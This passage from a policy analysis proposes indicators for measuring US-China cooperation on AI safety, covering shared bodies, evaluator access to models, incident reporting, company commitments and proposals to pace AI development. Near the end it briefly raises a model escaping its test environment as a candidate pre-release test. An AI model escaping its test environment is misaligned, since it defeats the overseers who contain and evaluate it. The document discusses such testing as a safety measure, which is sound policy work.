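| Membership overlap | Official bodies with both the US and China / all bodies counted | 2 of 4 |
| Shared tests | Safety tests that both blocs run / tests that either runs | Unknown |
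| Evaluators' access | Leading models that the other bloc can test before release / all leading models | Unknown |
| Incident reporting | Incidents reported to the other government / incidents that meet a shared definition | No published definition, so no rate |
| Company commitments | Companies from each bloc that make the same commitments | 1 Chinese company among the first 16 signatories in 2024 |
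| Joint safety papers | Observed joint papers / expected joint papers | Unknown |

Two of the four official bodies, the bilateral dialogue and the UN dialogue, include both countries. The institutes' network and the World AI Cooperation Organization do not. This indicator measures who may attend, so researchers should publish it separately from the other indicators.

Access to models should count as cooperation only when the developer has to grant it, as it does before release. Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release. The American institute published tests of DeepSeek's models in autumn 2025, but this was not cooperation because nobody in China had to agree to it.

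That indicator also needs a baseline. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, both American, nearly agreed in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. If rival companies in the same country struggle to agree on this, a lack of access between the blocs may be due as much to commercial secrecy as to geopolitics. Comparing access between blocs with access within them would help to separate these two causes.

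Incident reports are hard to interpret even with a shared definition. If neither government sends an alert for a year, there may have been no serious incidents, or one side may not have reported one. Regular test calls would be a better early measure, and they would check for the weakness that the 1999 bombing exposed. Each government could publish the share of its calls that the other answered within an hour, without revealing anything about a real incident.

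The figure for companies comes from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 developers, including China's Zhipu AI, made around the Seoul summit in 2024. They promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. Signing the same document shows what the companies declared, but to tell whether their commitments are comparable in practice, researchers would have to check what each company published, what result would make it stop developing a model, and whether anyone outside the company can see that result.

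### Proposals to slow AI development

Some AI company employees want cooperation to include controlling the speed of development. In the July 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 of them asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Such tools would be a step towards a verified limit. But the letter is a request to one government, so it does not itself count as cooperation between blocs.

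Any agreement on pace would have to address each side's fear of the other's lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to safety measures that could stop it from catching up. China might refuse a limit that slowed both countries equally, because it would preserve the American lead. Washington would find it hard to accept one that let China catch up, especially as Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

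The commentary in Caixin suggests a smaller step, that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system. They could begin with a requirement that doesn't restrict their competition in AI, such as testing whether a model can escape its test environment. If each government required the test at home and both published the procedure, outsiders could compare the requirements. The test would be joint only if evaluators from both countries ran it on the same model. For it to serve as a verified limit, a failed test would have to block the release, and the other side would have to be able to confirm that it had.
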